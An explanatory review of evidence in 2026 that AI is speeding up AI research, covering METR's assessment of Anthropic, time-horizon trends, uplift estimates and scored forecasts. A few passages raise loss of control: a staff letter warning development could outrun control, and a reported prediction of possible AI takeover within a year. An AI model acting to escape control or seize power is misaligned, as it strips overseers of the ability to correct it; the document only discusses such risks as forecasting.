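Employees' own estimates are higher. In spring 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what question they were given and how long they spent answering it. An outside estimate from just before the model's announcement, in *My picture of the present in AI*, was much lower, putting the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and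 1.6 times by the spring.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence about risk. METR thought the survey was uninformative because few people had answered, the answer options were coarse and the framing may have influenced the replies. It also cited its own experience that people answer such questions badly. A survey can still be useful for tracking changes over time if the same people answer the same question each time.

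### Trends in what the models can do

Tests of finished models don't rely on self-reports. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

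A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, while the older rate, a doubling every seven months, is a little over threefold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already put the pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of training compute. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can raise that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once it devotes half, the amount can grow only about as fast as its total compute.

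The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. The horizon was growing tenfold a year at both the start and end of 2026, so there was no sign of further acceleration either, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. At this pace the horizon would reach about 270 hours by late 2027. Measurement will also get harder, because a skilled person would need nearly seven working weeks to attempt one task of that length for comparison.

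In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four trends in AI ability and found that three had accelerated. The result held across four ways of selecting the models. Reasoning models showed both a one-time jump in ability and a faster rate of improvement.

The acceleration came in 2024, however, when coding agents were still too weak to do much AI research. Epoch AI connects it with several changes that arrived within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. These trends are good evidence that AI progress accelerated but poor evidence that AI caused it, because a better training method that people invented would produce the same acceleration.

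### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Separating the causes required information from inside a company, which METR gathered at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try them. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

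METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

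Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It had commercial reasons both to appear fast and to keep its methods secret. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of what METR says, as its staff had more relevant evidence than anyone else who has published on the subject.

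Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence METR could publish was the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
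| Alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as they had before. The 95% interval for this estimate is narrower than the true uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

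The estimate is this sensitive partly because AI ability has no natural unit, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Changing the scale can turn steady progress into accelerating progress, even if the models stay the same.

The estimated speedup also depends on where the break in the trend is placed. When Anthropic fitted its own index in the spring, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 showed the rate of improvement rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. Placing it at the next version, released a few months later, showed a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, because that estimate rested on very few models. By October there were more results, including some from unreleased models, and they made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

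A mixture of the two is possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the later slope was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's public index, each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

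The 1.4 in METR's table fits this account fairly well, because the whole industry's pace did not double again when Anthropic's did. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, so nostalgebraist could be right about how the acceleration began even if METR is right about what sustains it.

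Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, it alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast if the overall pace had doubled, or 1.72 times as fast if the overall pace had risen 1.9-fold.

Some of the testimony explains how AI could have this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues had often skipped experiments that would take a day or more just to code, and that with AI's help they now test many more ideas. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned a competing explanation, hiring, and one of them considered it probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR's figure of 80% is an informed guess, and outsiders can't check it because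 METR's reasons for choosing it are redacted.

It roughly agrees with Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa, in the private version the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

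Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning sign if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

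METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the most direct evidence yet that a shortage of experiments or ideas was not about to halt the speed-up. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic's supply of computing power was also still growing, which may have prevented a shortage that would appear if the growth stopped.

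The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. The time horizon and most of Epoch AI's measures have the same limitation. If models have improved much less at choosing what to work on, none of these measures would show it.

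### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, because their labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, estimates how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets to about tenfold in three steps:

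1. **From overall progress to software.** Cotra treats progress as growth in effective compute, which comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. Training compute grew no faster than before, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If software used to supply half of the growth, it now has to improve 3 times as fast. If it used to supply two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
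2. **From software to labour.** Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that research effort is the square root of one multiplied by the other. If AI has raised only the labour, the uplift must be the square of the speed-up in software, which is 4 to 9.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff and computing power still grow at about their old rates, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

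A worked example suggests that Cotra's third adjustment is modest. Suppose software improvements used to triple efficiency every year and now come 2.5 times as fast. After three months, efficiency is 50% above its old trend. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, keeping up the pace now takes 50% more effort. With computing power unchanged, that means 2.25 times as much labour (1.5²), so a range of 4 to 9 becomes 9 to 20.

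The answer depends far more on the starting figure. The table shows the first two steps applied to several estimates of the overall pace, assuming that software previously accounted for half of progress.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Uplift to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times (AI's contribution alone) | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
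| 2 times (METR's judgement) | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 5 times | 25 times |

The second step is the most doubtful. The square-root formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing. If the elasticity were 0.5, research on the same chips could never go more than twice as fast, so no amount of labour would make software improve 3 times as fast. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, then extra labour must partly make up for scarce experiments, at least so far.

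Cotra compares her "tenfold" speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. A team of ten in place of each researcher would get less done, because its members would duplicate work and have to coordinate. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's messaging system in October, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's estimate. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, since plausible inputs to Cotra's calculation give anything from about 3 to 25. Staff may also have misjudged their own speedup, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

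### Is the acceleration sustaining itself?

Even a tenfold uplift could produce only a one-time increase in pace. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must help researchers enough to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test in September whose break-even point is a rise of about 15% in research productivity for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated the actual rise at about 9%, which was generous because it relied on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them.

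If research speed is proportional to productivity, then with a 9% productivity gain per point, each point takes nearly 6% longer than the one before (1.15/1.09), and after 20 points the pace has fallen to about a third of what it was. With a 20% gain, each point takes 4% less time, and after 20 points the pace has more than doubled.

The November findings allow a rough new estimate of how much uplift rises per AECI point, made by dividing the growth in uplift over a period by the points gained in that period. According to dprkay, the AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year on METR's graph.

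| Uplift at the start | Uplift in October 2026 | Points gained | Rise in productivity per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in October 2025 | 10 times (Cotra) | 29 | 8% |
| None in October 2025 | 12 times (staff poll) | 29 | 9% |
| 4 times in April 2026 (staff survey) | 12 times (staff poll) | 16 | 7% |
| 1.6 times in April 2026 (outside estimate) | 10 times (Cotra) | 16 | 12% |

All four are below 15%. The first two are overestimates, because AI was already helping somewhat in October 2025. A 15% rise at each of 29 points would require an uplift of about 58-fold. By this test, even a tenfold uplift and a doubled pace do not show that the acceleration sustains itself.

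The margin is unreliable. The calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, but the two scales may differ. The last row compares two different kinds of estimate and comes close to the threshold. The return on the latest points also matters more than the average return, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the return was rising.

The threshold may be lower than 15%. Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If the same effort now produces more progress, AI needs to help less for the loop to sustain itself. Davidson thinks this effect is small if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. The effect deserves more weight if one doubts METR's claim, because something else would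 then have to explain the extra progress.

Davidson now thinks AI provides much more research labour as it improves than he had expected. He changed his view less on whether that labour can keep replacing scarce experiments. The doubled pace rules out the strictest versions of the computing bottleneck, but computing power could still run short later, and some better algorithms may help only when companies train larger models. Davidson considers the findings strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

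The shape of the curve doesn't settle the matter either. METR's main analysis fits one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after it, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would make the line keep getting steeper. dprkay's guess of 1.5 times for much of 2026 and 2 times more recently would be a sign of continued steepening, but a year of scores with wide error bars can't distinguish that from a single change of slope. The November findings make it much more likely that AI has sped up AI research. They don't overturn Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback is getting stronger but was probably still too weak to sustain acceleration without more chips and staff.

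## What have researchers and forecasters predicted, and how have they fared?

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before surprised many people who forecast AI progress. Researchers and forecasters have been estimating the chance of such a speed-up for at least ten years, and some of their predictions can now be compared with what happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

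In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers answered the same question about an argument for an intelligence explosion: "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years.

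*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

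*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers from all three years. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues, but only about 300 answered each question below. "Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
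|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance of explosive technological progress 2 years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and the date by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Their views on what would happen after that hardly changed, so they seem to have expected takeoff to start sooner but not to be any faster.

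The dates are unreliable, partly because they depend on how the question was worded. Respondents asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. People who named a year for a given probability expected human-level AI in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34 years. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and they answered before reasoning models or capable coding agents existed.

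### Interviews about automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally does research on its own.

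The main division was between researchers at leading AI companies, who mostly thought small improvements would be enough to get there, and academics, who more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics said their own culture rewards criticism, and sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. Some company researchers also admitted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Inside knowledge, incentives and self-selection could all produce this division, and 25 interviews aren't enough to separate them, especially since 157 other invited researchers didn't take part.

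Participants agreed more about what would be hardest to automate. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Anthropic still reported this weakness in its own models in June 2026.

Participants also named developments that would change their minds, and some of these have since happened. Five mentioned feats such as winning mathematics competitions or discovering new algorithms. One suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, which is about what Cotra estimates for Anthropic in October 2026. Another named a 40-hour time horizon and thought it might take five more doublings, which would have lasted until the summer of 2028 at the old rate of one every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public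 models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. At the current rate, models would reach 40 hours about two months later.

By July 2026, many employees of leading AI companies were worried about the pace of AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them warned of a real risk that it could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signers are not a random sample, so their statement doesn't show what a typical employee expects.

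### The chance of a threefold speed-up

In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of predictions. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events in general.

For the main question, participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least a threefold speed-up. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

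They then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement had been about whether AI would get that good. Both groups still thought a threefold speed-up unlikely. The experts gave it better than even odds only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then.

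The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5%, while the experts' was above 18%. These medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

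The question is still open. METR's twofold estimate describes one company, uses a capabilities index instead of effective compute, and has a different starting period. But it is easier to imagine the answer being yes than it was in 2025. For example, if growth in effective compute were twice the 2018–2024 rate at the start of 2027 and rose steadily to four times that rate by the end of 2028, it would average three times that rate over the two years.

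### Davidson's forecast of the length of takeoff

Davidson's 2023 model gave a median of 2.9 years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how much more effective compute the later AI would need. Davidson allowed for anything from ten times to a billion times as much, with values around 10,000 the most likely, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. To grow 10,000-fold in 2.9 years, effective compute must multiply by about 24 each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about nine months and a billionfold increase six and a half years.

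Predictions of how long takeoff will last can't be scored yet, because nobody has established whether AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, or when it first could. Davidson's dates already look too late. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, and his median scenario had AI doing much of the research on AI and chips around 2040. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

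### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed forecast of a fast takeoff. In its scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research, and is far better than humans at everything by the end of that year. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans in all areas. Their median dates were later, because such AI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it.

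They have since revised their dates several times, using two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
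|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 (the whole team) |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change partly to new measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the new doubling time, lowering that requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

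Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the team moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier in August. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. That put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

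Their methods for predicting when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They got the February date by taking their August model and keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. That model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, and the team have not worked out why it was wrong, so the February date deserves little confidence. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives July or September 2027 without assuming any further acceleration, but that trend also relies on METR's heavily redacted report.

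### Predictions and outcomes

Forecasts about mathematics and coding have mostly been too cautious, while *AI 2027* was too optimistic about its first year.

| Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050 (even chance) | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Best score on a hard programming test is 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
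| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A set of numerical predictions for 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | AI speeds up AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic by October |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | About 1.7 times at Anthropic |

The 2023 respondents gave an even chance of success by 2050, which leaves some chance of success by 2026, so a single early result wouldn't prove them wrong. But they also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and it took about three. Experts were still divided in 2025. In a survey that year, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another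 quarter gave it only 30%.

The programming result is less certain. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cautions that the test's problems change over time and scores on later sets may be lower. Even so, the median expert had not expected AI to reach that score until 2030.

Greenblatt's forecast, which Mowshowitz reports, may have missed by less than the table suggests. If Anthropic's overall pace rose by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of what METR thought plausible, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. The speed-up also seems to have grown during the year. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues estimated it at only 1.2 times in May, so the average for 2026 could be near the top of his range. On METR's central estimate, he still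 seems to have expected too little, especially for the autumn.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at 65% of the expected pace. The predictions covered about nine months, so the world ended up roughly three months behind the scenario. The team had also overestimated the uplift from AI coding tools in early 2025, because METR had not yet published the trial in which those tools slowed developers down. AI Futures Project thought uplift had only just reached the assumed level by late 2025.

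*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks when well-known forecasters expected AI to match humans. All but one of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Forecasters who respond this strongly to the latest year of evidence could be overreacting now, as some probably did in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of predictions for 2025. People who expected powerful AI soon did about as well as people who expected it much later, so there is little reason to trust one group's record over the other's.

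A 1960 forecast of world population shows how an accelerating curve can mislead. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026). Starting from the 1960 population of about 3 billion, such a curve gives about 5.1 billion for 1987, close to the true figure of 5 billion, but 7.6 billion for 2000, when the true figure was 6.1 billion. It worked for a generation and then failed because people began having fewer children, which the earlier data could not have revealed.

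### Predictions that nobody can score yet

The survey question about an intelligence explosion assumes AI does nearly all research and development, and no such AI exists. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with full automation and no new chips. Progress before that point can make these forecasts more or less plausible, but it can't confirm them.

Christiano's 2018 forecast, that world output would probably double over four years before it first doubled in one, is also still open. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. World output has not begun a four-year doubling, and even if growth jumped to 19% a year immediately, the doubling would take until late 2030. If output doubled within a single year before then, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's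 definition.

It may be impossible to tell for years whether progress has become self-sustaining. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* follows a small extra gain in AI ability. Assume that gains take six months to feed back into research, and that without this feedback the extra gain would shrink by 63% in a year because research gets harder. The extra gain then grows by about 7% in a year if the reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold for self-sustaining growth, and shrinks by about 7% if it is 0.9. METR's estimate of Anthropic's change of pace had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, which is too imprecise to reveal such a difference.

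### Why one panel still gives dates near 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will reach a similar milestone, being able to do all white-collar work, before 2028.

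The panel's milestone is demanding because its date depends on the last occupation that AI masters. AI could do nearly all programming and mathematics and still lack the skills of, say, an excellent negotiator. Panel members who doubt that automated AI research would quickly fix such weaknesses have good reason to choose a late date. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

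Their shorter-term forecasts suggest that they expected progress to slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The same experts gave an even chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight in three or four years would mean a doubling only every two and a half to three years.

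METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, so it doesn't directly test these forecasts, which are for 80%. But if the 80% horizon has also been doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about seven hours at the end of 2026, twice what the experts expected, and will pass eight hours in January 2027.
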